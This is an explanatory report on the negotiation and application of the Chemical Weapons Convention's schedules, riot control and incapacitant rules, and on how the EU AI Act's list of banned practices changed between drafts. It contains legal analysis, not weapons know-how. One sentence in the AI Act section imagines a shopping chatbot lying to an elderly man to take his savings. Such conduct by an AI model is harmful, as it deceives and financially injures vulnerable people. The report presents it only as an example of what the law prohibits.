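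Negotiators also disagreed about thresholds for the listed chemicals. The United States wanted to tie them to "militarily significant quantities". For Schedule 2 chemicals, it proposed no declaration up to 1 tonne a year, annual declarations between 1 and 10 tonnes, and inspections above 10 tonnes. East Germany objected that nobody had agreed on what quantity was militarily significant, that it depended on the operation, and that several small plants could together make enough for an attack. It preferred a separate threshold for each precursor, equal to the amount needed to make one tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical.

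East Germany's criticism was sound, but a separate threshold for every chemical would have been harder to administer. The treaty uses the American figures for Schedule 2 precursors, with declarations above 1 tonne and inspections above 10 tonnes. Its thresholds for the toxic chemicals in the same schedule are much lower.

Many developing countries worried more about trade. In August 1989 the Group of 21, the non-aligned members of the Conference on Disarmament, said it opposed any measure that might hamper its members' chemical industries or the transfer of technology. These countries regarded Western suppliers' export controls as discriminatory. In June 1992 a group including China, India, Iran and Mexico submitted its own texts on the definitions, the schedule guidelines and economic development.

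The chairman's commentary, the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), says the agreed definitions largely reflect the group's position. On trade, the group got a commitment in the preamble to promote "free trade in chemicals", but no ban on export controls among members. The schedules also became lists for restricting trade with countries outside the treaty, to which members had to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals in 2000.

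### The two layers of the treaty

Article II defines chemical weapons, while the schedules set out what members must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. The annex on chemicals states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A company can therefore make 10,000 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics without breaking the treaty, as long as it declares the plant and allows inspections. A government breaches the treaty if it keeps even a few kilograms of an unlisted poison to attack people. Chlorine, for instance, is on no schedule, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a state fills bombs with it.

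The annex gives guidelines for placing a chemical in a schedule. The differences between them often come down to a word or two:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty | "High risk" | "Significant risk" | "Risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would enable" use as a weapon | "Could enable" it | "Might enable" it |
| Role as a precursor | Used in the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Used in a reaction at the final stage, or otherwise important | Important in making Schedule 1 chemicals or Schedule 2 precursors |
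| Peaceful use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Amiton, thiodiglycol | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |
| Main duties | No more than 1 tonne per country, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | Declaration above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times that amount | Declaration above 30 tonnes; inspection above 200 tonnes |

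The criteria are to "be taken into account", so a chemical need not meet all of them. Past use as a weapon counts towards both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, and the size of phosgene's market keeps it out of Schedule 1. This was a sensible compromise, because Schedule 1's limit of one tonne per country would have shut down a large industry. It also means that a chemical can be an effective weapon and still face the lightest controls.

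Moving a chemical to another schedule can change the limits on it, as happened with BZ, which incapacitates people. In February 1989 BZ was in Schedule 1, where a one-tonne limit would have applied to each country's entire stock. By June 1992 it was in Schedule 2, which has no upper limit for permitted purposes. The drafters compensated with a special threshold, and under the final treaty a plant that handles more than 1 kilogram of BZ a year must declare it.

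The negotiations brought toxins under stricter control. Several Western countries wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover them because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, while the socialist states thought the existing ban was enough. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in late 1989, and ricin and saxitoxin were placed in Schedule 1. Producing them for weapons was already illegal, but member states now had to declare facilities that made them for permitted purposes and open those facilities to inspection.

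### A plant at 25 and 40 tonnes

A government must declare a plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. If a plant makes 25 tonnes one year and 40 the next, its government has to declare the site only for the second year. If the company plans the increase, the government must report it before that year begins. After the year ends, the government reports the output as a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes.

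Once the plant crosses the declaration threshold, the organisation in The Hague learns where it is and roughly how much it makes. Routine inspections start only above 200 tonnes. The ban applies in both years. If the government intends the 25 tonnes for weapons, they are chemical weapons under Article II, and making them violates Article I even though the government does not have to declare the site.

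The United States had proposed the 30-tonne figure. An informal paper of March 1987, by experts from Brazil, East Germany and the Netherlands, had suggested separate lines for precursors and for chemicals that are themselves toxic, such as phosgene. Applying the earlier-wording test to the plant gives these results:

| Declaration line | Where it comes from | 25 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
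| 5 tonnes | Lower 1987 figure for precursors | Declare | Declare |
| 30 tonnes | US proposal, 1989 text and 1993 treaty | No declaration | Declare |
| 50 tonnes | Upper 1987 figure for precursors, lower figure for toxic chemicals | No declaration | No declaration |
| 500 tonnes | Upper 1987 figure for toxic chemicals | No declaration | No declaration |

The declaration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals, which appeared as "[30]" tonnes in the Conference on Disarmament text of 1989, stayed the same in the 1993 treaty but applied to fewer activities. The 1989 text covered processing, consumption and transfer as well as production, so a factory that bought 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and used it up would have had to be declared. Under the treaty, only factories that produce the chemical have to be declared.

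Verification became stricter over the same period. The 1989 draft provided only for data reports on Schedule 3 chemicals, and delegations disagreed about whether to add spot checks. The final treaty allows inspectors into the larger plants. It therefore requires information from fewer kinds of site than the 1989 draft did, but lets inspectors verify more of that information.

### Low concentrations

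The 30-tonne threshold does not settle how to count a chemical that makes up only a small part of a mixture. The treaty says that declarations are "generally not required for mixtures containing a low concentration" of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and present in large enough amounts, to pose a risk to the treaty. The text gives no percentage and leaves the guidelines to the Conference of the States Parties, the regular meeting of all members.

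Leaving such details for later suited the chairman's general approach. Where negotiators had not reached consensus, he wanted clear basic obligations and implementation rules that could "mature and evolve in the course of future practice", as he wrote in the explanatory note.

At first each government set its own minimum percentage at which a Schedule 2 chemical in a mixture counted. The United States set it at 30 percent, while some other governments set it lower. Two identical plants in different countries could thus have different duties under the same treaty.

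In May 2000 the members agreed that mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or Schedule 2 precursor need no declaration. If a plant's 40 tonnes of such a chemical exist only as a quarter of a 160-tonne mixture, its government no longer has to declare the plant. In a country that had previously used a lower limit, this decision narrowed the category without changing the treaty's text.

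The members did not agree on a concentration limit for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until December 2009. One of these chemicals, PFIB, is an unwanted by-product of making fluorine-based plastics, so the limit largely decided whether those factories had to declare anything. The members exempted mixtures containing 1 percent or less. For mixtures containing between 1 and 10 percent, a plant is exempt only if its yearly amount of the chemical stays below the level at which inspections begin, which is 1 tonne for PFIB. Above 10 percent, the ordinary thresholds apply.

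A factory that produces 2 tonnes of PFIB a year as 5 percent of a mixture must declare it and may be inspected under the 2009 decision, but would not have had to declare it under a 30 percent rule. The members had again widened the category for such factories without amending the treaty.

These percentages determine which plants the organisation can select for routine inspections. At a declared plant, inspectors can examine records and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. They cannot select an undeclared plant, even if it looks suspicious. Another member would have to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, and no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

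The percentages in the mixture rule matter mostly for governments that intend to comply, since a government running a secret weapons programme could leave the plant out of its declaration. Before 2009, an inspector comparing two countries' declarations could not tell whether one had fewer PFIB plants or a rule that exempted more of them. A common limit makes the declarations comparable, provided each government writes it into national law.

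## Riot control agents, incapacitants and unlisted chemicals since 1993

The schedules determine which chemical plants governments declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). But the hardest disputes since 1993 have concerned chemicals released on people: an anaesthetic aerosol in a Moscow theatre, chlorine in Syrian towns, a nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England, and tear gas in Ukrainian trenches. None of these chemicals was scheduled at the time, so governments had to argue from the treaty's general definition of a chemical weapon and its exceptions.

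### Tear gas and the 1992 compromise

Riot control agents, such as the tear gas CS, were awkward for the negotiators because police in most countries use them. A treaty that covered every chemical able to cause "temporary incapacitation", with no exception for the police, would have made police stocks illegal, but leaving tear gas out altogether would have let armies use it in battle.

The United States wanted to keep some military uses of riot control agents. Its troops in Vietnam had used CS to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels, and it had long held that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except "in defensive military modes to save lives", for example to control rioting prisoners of war. Most other governments wanted a complete ban in war. They argued in part that soldiers attacked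 with gas cannot tell at once whether it is lethal, and may retaliate with something worse.

In 1992 the negotiators settled on three clauses, which appear in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, its edition of the treaty:

- Each member "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".
- A riot control agent is any chemical "not listed in a Schedule" that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends.
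- "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" is among the purposes for which a state may hold toxic chemicals.

A chemical's category affects how much a state has to declare about it. A state that owns chemical weapons must report their exact location and quantity, and then destroy them. For riot control agents, a state gives only the name, formula and registry number of each chemical, so its declaration does not show how many gas grenades it has.

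The words "not listed in a Schedule" exclude some irritants from the definition of riot control agents. Chloropicrin irritates the eyes much as CS does, but the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) lists it in Schedule 3, so no state can classify it as a riot control agent. The Convention restricts herbicides, which American forces also used in Vietnam, more weakly than tear gas. Its preamble recognises an existing ban on using them "as a method of warfare", but no article repeats it.

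The negotiators defined neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement". The US Senate took advantage of this when it approved the treaty in 1997. It required the president to keep Ford's order in force and said that American troops could use riot control agents in some peacekeeping operations. The ban on using the agents as a method of warfare still restricted the troops. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules were a "straitjacket", because soldiers could sometimes shoot people they could not legally gas. President George W. Bush later authorised limited use in Iraq.

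### CS grenades in Ukraine

Ukraine says Russian forces have used munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals in more than 14,000 cases since 2022, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News. Western intelligence services found that Russian troops were using gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then firing on them, much as American troops had done in Vietnam.

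The OPCW has examined only a few of these cases. On 20 September 2024, border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. The soldier who went to look noticed a pungent smell, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the stained soil beside it. A second report, OPCW (2025), found CS in all the grenades Ukraine had handed over from further incidents. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* dates those incidents to October 2024. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes a third case, in which guards shot at an approaching drone in February 2025 and found two CS grenades with its burned remains.

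None of these reports identifies who used the gas. Ukraine had asked for technical assistance, so the teams interviewed witnesses, checked the chain of custody and had the samples analysed. Arms Control Today noted that the OPCW needs a "specific substantiated request" from a member to start a formal investigation of alleged use. Russia has taken advantage of this. In September 2026, *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине* (Балакирев, 2026) quoted Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, who questioned the experts' honesty and pointed out that the organisation's staff had still not named a culprit.

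Ukraine then ran its own investigation to prove who was responsible. It was the first country to use a form of OPCW expert support that has existed since 2018, according to h.ua's *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (2026). Its investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the Illinka grenade. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says their evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but it did not rule on who was responsible.

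On 19 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven CS grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. A notice of suspicion is not a conviction and does not guarantee that Popov will ever appear in court (*Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop such attacks and asked for the OPCW's mechanisms to be used to identify the perpetrators.

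The wording has not been the main obstacle to enforcement. Russia denies using CS and accuses Ukraine of using it, but does not argue that armies may legally drop it into trenches. The 1992 clause also helps the prosecutors, who have charged Popov under a Ukrainian law against ordering the use of means of warfare that international law prohibits. If the American view had prevailed and the treaty had left out tear gas, they would have had to rely on the Geneva Protocol, whose coverage of tear gas was disputed for decades.

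Both sides also make accusations about chloropicrin. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* recounts that in 2024 the United States sanctioned Russian government bodies and companies after determining that Russia had used chloropicrin and riot control agents. Российская газета's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026) reports that Russia has told the OPCW it found chloropicrin smoke grenades at Ukrainian positions. If either accusation is true, the user cannot defend itself by disputing the meaning of "method of warfare", because chloropicrin falls directly under the ban on chemical weapons.

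### From incapacitants to "central nervous system-acting chemicals"

In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building to knock everyone out before they stormed it. Russia's health minister said the aerosol contained a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that doctors use in anaesthesia. The aerosol killed 129 hostages by the US State Department's count, which LatestLY quotes.

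The legality of the operation depended largely on the word "including". The treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so law enforcement must cover more than riot control, and a government can argue that its police may use toxic chemicals other than tear gas. Opponents of this reading argued that the drafters had defined riot control agents because these were the only chemicals they wanted police to use on people. Even on the permissive reading, the "types and quantities" of a chemical must suit its purpose, and an aerosol that killed roughly 15 percent of the hostages was poorly suited to rescuing them.

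No member asked the OPCW to inspect. Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty. In 2011 the court accepted the decision to use the gas, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly and failing to investigate it properly. The court did not need to interpret the chemical treaty's law enforcement clause to reach that finding.

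Switzerland tried to get members to discuss "incapacitating chemical agents" at the review conferences of 2008 and 2013, but those conferences worked by consensus and their final reports left the subject out. From about 2014, Australia and other supporters of a ban used the term "central nervous system-acting chemicals" instead.

The old term described a result, temporary incapacitation, which tear gas can also produce. It also implied that victims would survive. The new term, "central nervous system-acting chemicals", describes how the chemicals work, which allowed the OPCW's scientific advisers to separate them from riot control agents. The advisers found that the effects of these chemicals usually go beyond temporary irritation. As an aerosol they "can have a very low safety margin", because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently and the police need it to act fast. OPCW members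 relied on this advice in the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021).

That decision, adopted on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, declares the aerosolised use of these chemicals "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Australia, the United States and Switzerland initiated it, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), and 52 countries sponsored it (OPCW, 2021). The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says the effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

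The proposal was narrower as well as renamed. It covered only aerosols, and only in law enforcement, so governments could support it without calling into question their tear gas, hospital anaesthetics or drugs for executions. This probably made it easier to build a majority, but some members still disagreed, so the decision would have failed if it had needed consensus. The more important change may have been that supporters stopped waiting for consensus. The Conference of the States Parties can decide matters of substance by two thirds of the votes cast, and by then members had already voted on several contested questions about Syria.

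Russia objected at both stages. When the OPCW's Executive Council voted in March 2021, Shulgin (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, called the text a way round Article XV, which governs amendments. According to TASS, the Russian ambassador complained in December that the decision did not specify which chemicals it banned, and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields. Several other governments abstained because the decision was put to a vote without consensus, according to Quinn (2021) in *OPCW*, a summary of the conference.

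The complaint about the missing list is weak, because farmers and drug companies do not spray people for law enforcement, and any list would have been out of date as soon as a chemist made a new opioid. The objection about amendments is stronger. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so a majority may interpret the law enforcement clause but cannot rewrite it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the majority interpreted or rewrote it here.

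Even the decision's supporters disagreed about its force. The US State Department said the vote had effectively ended the exemption, but South Korea, one of the sponsors, said the decision "does not create any obligations". A Russian diplomat told TASS it would have no legal or practical meaning. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that the ten opponents may not feel bound by it.

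If the 2021 understanding had existed in 2002, Russia would have had a much weaker legal defence, since the text closely describes the theatre operation. But it would not have given inspectors any warning. Members must declare the chemicals they hold "for riot control purposes", but a government that keeps a fentanyl aerosol for hostage rescues can say that this is a different purpose, and the decision did not add a duty to declare such stocks.

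### Adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. No Novichok was on the schedules, but Britain treated the attack as a use of chemical weapons, and the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity.

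That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, responded by proposing five groups of chemicals, including carbamates, a different type of nerve agent. The OPCW's technical staff concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia eventually dropped it. In November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus. A list made this compromise easier than a definition would have, because each side could add its own entries without changing the other's.

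The additions left out Russia's fifth group, the ingredients specific to the new agents, and some closely related chemicals. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

| Activity with a newly listed agent | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Using it as a weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Keeping a stock for use as a weapon | Banned; the state must declare and destroy any it has | The same |
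| Having a plant that made it for weapons after 1945 | The state must declare the plant | The same |
| Making it for research or protection | Allowed in amounts that fit the purpose | Limit of 1 tonne per country for all Schedule 1 chemicals together; OPCW inspects the main production sites |
| Sending it to another member for a permitted purpose | No special rule | Both governments notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass it on |
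| Sending it to a country outside the treaty | Banned if for weapons | Banned |

The third row is the same in both columns because the treaty's definition of a weapons plant covers plants for Schedule 1 chemicals and for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. A government could not lawfully have hidden an old Novichok factory in 2018 on the grounds that its product was unlisted.

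The nerve-agent poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny provides a test of what the listing changed. It happened in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect. The OPCW found that the agent resembled two of the new entries but was not itself on the list. Its director-general nevertheless said that poisoning a person with a nerve agent counted as a use of chemical weapons.

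The Stockholm research institute SIPRI records that the European Union, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia and were not satisfied with the answers. Western governments had also imposed sanctions after Salisbury, so the gap in the list did not visibly change their response.

Listing matters more for laboratories that work with these agents openly. A defence laboratory that makes a listed Novichok to test gas masks now has to follow the production limits and reporting rules. Those rules do not apply to an unlisted relative, so other governments have less information about work on it, even though the ban covers both agents.

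### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is a basic material for the chemical industry. It is not on any of the treaty's schedules, and because it is an element, it also falls outside the rules for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. When Syria joined the treaty in 2013, it did not have to declare its ordinary chlorine supplies, though it would have had to declare any bombs filled with the gas.

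Reports of chlorine attacks began within months. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded in 2014 that someone had used the gas repeatedly as a weapon in three Syrian villages. The mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible, so in 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW. The joint investigation blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017.

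OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 to set up their own Investigation and Identification Team to attribute responsibility, according to The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* (2021). The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on 24 and 30 March and a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on 25 March. Sarin had been in Schedule 1 from the start, while chlorine was unlisted, but the team treated all three attacks as uses of chemical weapons and the members responded to them together. This direct comparison shows that the ban did not depend on whether a chemical was listed.

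The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to disclose its remaining weapons and facilities. When Syria failed to, the treaty's member states voted in April 2021, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights, including its vote. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* points out that they had never used the treaty's provision for such measures before. The suspension had little practical effect, and by that December Syria had completed none of the steps required to regain its rights.

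Syria's supporters mainly disputed the evidence and the investigators' authority, rather than whether chlorine could be a chemical weapon. Russia tried to remove the investigative team's work from the OPCW's annual report, and Laos said the treaty gave no mandate for such a team. China said some countries had pushed for the suspension vote to serve geopolitical goals, according to CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021). Rewording the definition would not have answered any of these objections.

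If the treaty had defined chemical weapons by a list, the chlorine attacks would not have breached it. Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would have helped much less than the treaty's broader definition did. Syria would have had to declare its larger chlorine plants and open the largest to inspectors, but an air force needs only a few cylinders, which it can take from a water works. The OPCW would also have had to keep track of a very large number of ordinary chlorine plants worldwide.

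A listing is more useful for a chemical like sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, than for one like chlorine. Traces of sarin at a military site that Syria never declared are strong evidence of a secret programme, but a cylinder of chlorine there could be for treating water.

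## The EU AI Act's list of banned practices

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence into tiers. The strictest tier is a list of banned practices in Article 5. The next tier down covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and public bodies may use, subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. If a practice moves from the banned list to the high-risk tier, the Act allows it under those conditions.

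The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had four bans. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) lists them as bans on subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act as adopted in 2024 had eight bans, and an amendment in 2026 added two more.

The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after more than 30 hours of talks. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* reports that Parliament wanted more bans while governments wanted more exemptions, and publishes the wording the Council proposed during those talks.

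Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character over time and treating them badly as a result, either in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, such as religions, by their faces or bodies. Predictive policing here means estimating how likely someone is to commit a crime. The Act calls facial recognition at a distance "remote biometric identification", a term that also covers recognising people by their voice or gait.

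| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 | What changed, and who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Intent no longer required | Adds manipulative and deceptive techniques; harm must be "significant" | Close to Parliament's text | Widened by both; narrowed by Parliament's "significant" |
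| Exploiting vulnerable people | Ban covers age and disability | Adds social or economic situation | Also adds personality traits; harm must be "significant" | Age, disability, social or economic situation; "significant" harm | Widened by both; narrowed by "significant" |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone | Widened by both |
| Live facial recognition in public | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Council kept the exceptions; Parliament shortened them |
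| After-the-fact facial recognition | High-risk | High-risk | Ban, unless a judge approves a search over a serious crime | High-risk, with extra approval rules | Parliament moved it to the banned list; Council moved it back |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities | The same | Ban for police, border authorities, employers and schools | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk | Added by Parliament; narrowed by Council |
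| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | The same | Ban for "sensitive or protected" attributes | Ban on inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or orientation | Added by Parliament; narrowed by Council |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk | Ban | Ban if based "solely" on profiling or personality; otherwise high-risk | Moved up by Parliament; partly moved back by Council |
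| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Ban | Ban if untargeted | Added by Parliament |

Parliament asked for all the new bans. The Council widened some of the old ones, and where it narrowed bans, the changes mostly concerned the police. Governments were much more willing to restrict companies than to restrict their own officers.

### How much harm counts

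The ban on manipulation proposed in 2021 applied only to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" that were used in order to distort behaviour and were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an early analysis of the proposal, objected that this covered a very rare and narrow set of practices.

The adopted version, which appears in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies where distorting people's behaviour is the aim or the effect. It drops the words "physical or psychological", so losing money can count as harm, but the harm must now be "significant".

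If a shopping chatbot lied to a confused 85-year-old and persuaded him to spend his savings on a worthless investment, the adopted text would very likely cover it. The 2021 text would not have, because the lies were not subliminal and the loss was financial. However, a subliminal technique that made people mildly anxious for an afternoon might have been covered by the 2021 text but probably would not be covered by the adopted one. Overall, the ban became wider despite the new qualifier.

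The Commission issued guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Under the guidelines, whether harm is "significant" depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and small harms can add up to a significant one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the word means, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

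### Predictions based "solely" on a profile

Parliament's ban on predictive policing covered risk assessments of individuals and groups, and predictions based on a person's location or past offences. Civil society groups wanted a broader ban. KOK's *Annex Detailed recommendations Joint Statement Regulate Police AI* called for a ban on all predictive and profiling systems in criminal justice, including those that focus on places.

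During the final talks, the Council offered a much narrower ban. It would have prohibited placing someone "under criminal investigation solely based on the prediction", and only where there was neither reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts nor "meaningful human assessment". Police could have avoided the ban by having an officer properly review each prediction.

The adopted text is between the two. It bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

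The versions differ on a tool that scores residents by age, address and debts and flags the 50 with the highest scores for officers to watch. Parliament's text would have banned it, while the Council's offer would have allowed it because watching someone is not the same as opening a criminal investigation. The adopted Act bans it. If the police add witness statements about particular suspects, the tool is probably legal but high-risk. According to the guidelines, the ban generally does not cover a map that predicts which streets will have burglaries, because the map does not assess individuals.

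There is a reasonable case for "solely", because courts and prisons have long used risk assessments that combine a person's profile with their actual conduct, and a complete ban would have affected those too. But a police force could add one token fact to a profile and claim that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling. The guidelines try to prevent this by requiring the additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful. To apply that test, an authority has to find out how much each input contributes to the score, and it may need the vendor's help.

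### Facial recognition and the police

Negotiators kept the phrase "strictly necessary" from the Commission's proposal but changed the list of purposes for which live facial recognition could meet that standard.

The Council's 2022 position lengthened that list. Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* summarised the position as allowing police to use biometric identification when strictly necessary. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that governments also wanted to let officers identify anyone who refused to identify themselves during a check, and that prisons and border control areas would not count as public spaces. The exclusion of prisons and border control areas entered an explanatory recital of the adopted Act, which narrowed the ban without changing the text of Article 5.

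Civil liberties groups wanted no exceptions. They argued in a November 2023 letter, published by ENAR as *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, that police use of AI worsens an already large imbalance of power between the authorities and the people they watch. A year earlier, the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch had pointed out that the ban did not cover companies, public bodies other than the police, or stored footage, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*.

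The adopted Act allows live use for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Negotiation made the last of these considerably stricter:

| Text | Offences for which police may search for a suspect | Maximum sentence must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | The 32 types on the European arrest warrant list | 3 years |
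| Council, 2022 | The same 32, plus other offences chosen by each country | 3 years, or 5 for the others |
| Council's offer, December 2023 | 19 types | 4 years |
| Adopted Act | 16 types | 4 years |

The original 2021 list included fraud, so police could have scanned a railway station for a fraud suspect, which the adopted Act does not allow. Between the Council's offer and the final text, negotiators dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. They also shortened the time police have to request authorisation in an emergency from 48 hours to 24.

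Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, thought the remaining exceptions would allow permanent surveillance. More than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, so in Breyer's view police could always find a reason to scan any public place. The Act makes this harder by letting police use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person and by requiring each authorisation to be limited in time and area. But it does not cap the number of overlapping authorisations, so a lot depends on how strictly national judges read "strictly necessary".

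Live use also requires a national law permitting it, which a country can decline to pass. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by the digital rights network EDRi, encourages campaigners to press for complete national bans, which could also cover private companies.

The rules on stored footage, by contrast, became looser. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Parliament's text would have banned after-the-fact facial recognition in public places except in cases involving judicial approval and serious crime. Henning's first reports of the December deal suggested that police could search for people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime". The adopted Act requires only "a criminal offence", and police need no authorisation when they first try to identify a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence.

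Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of Parliament, called the final text an "attack on civil rights". Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights* reports that the changes were already in the full draft of 22 December, about two weeks after the political deal. Breyer said the wording allows police to use facial recognition against graffiti sprayers, for example, or against homeless people accused of trespassing. These cases would not have met the "serious crime" condition, so removing the word "serious" makes a real difference to what police may do. The change probably matters more in everyday policing than the exceptions for live use.

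### Emotion recognition and sensitive groups

Many researchers doubt that software can read emotions from faces. Parliament proposed banning emotion recognition in four areas. The Council agreed to two of them, the workplace and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and that version became law. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff are bored, but a border authority may use an AI lie detector on travellers if the system meets the high-risk requirements. If the technology does not work, it is hard to see why travellers need less protection from it than office workers.

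Under the guidelines, the workplace ban on emotion recognition is fairly broad. It covers job applicants, and its safety exception does not extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions, although it may analyse its customers' voices. The ban does not apply to software that infers emotions only from written text, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

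The Council wanted to let authorities use biometric categorisation to sort people by race, religion or political opinion where these had "a direct link with a specific crime or threat". Its draft mentioned religiously and politically motivated crimes. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch said member states seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable.

That exception is not in the adopted Act, but the ban leaves out the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Parliament won this point if the quoted phrase only lets police sort a photo archive by hair colour, but if it lets them sort people by presumed religion, governments got most of what they had asked for under a different wording.

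### National security

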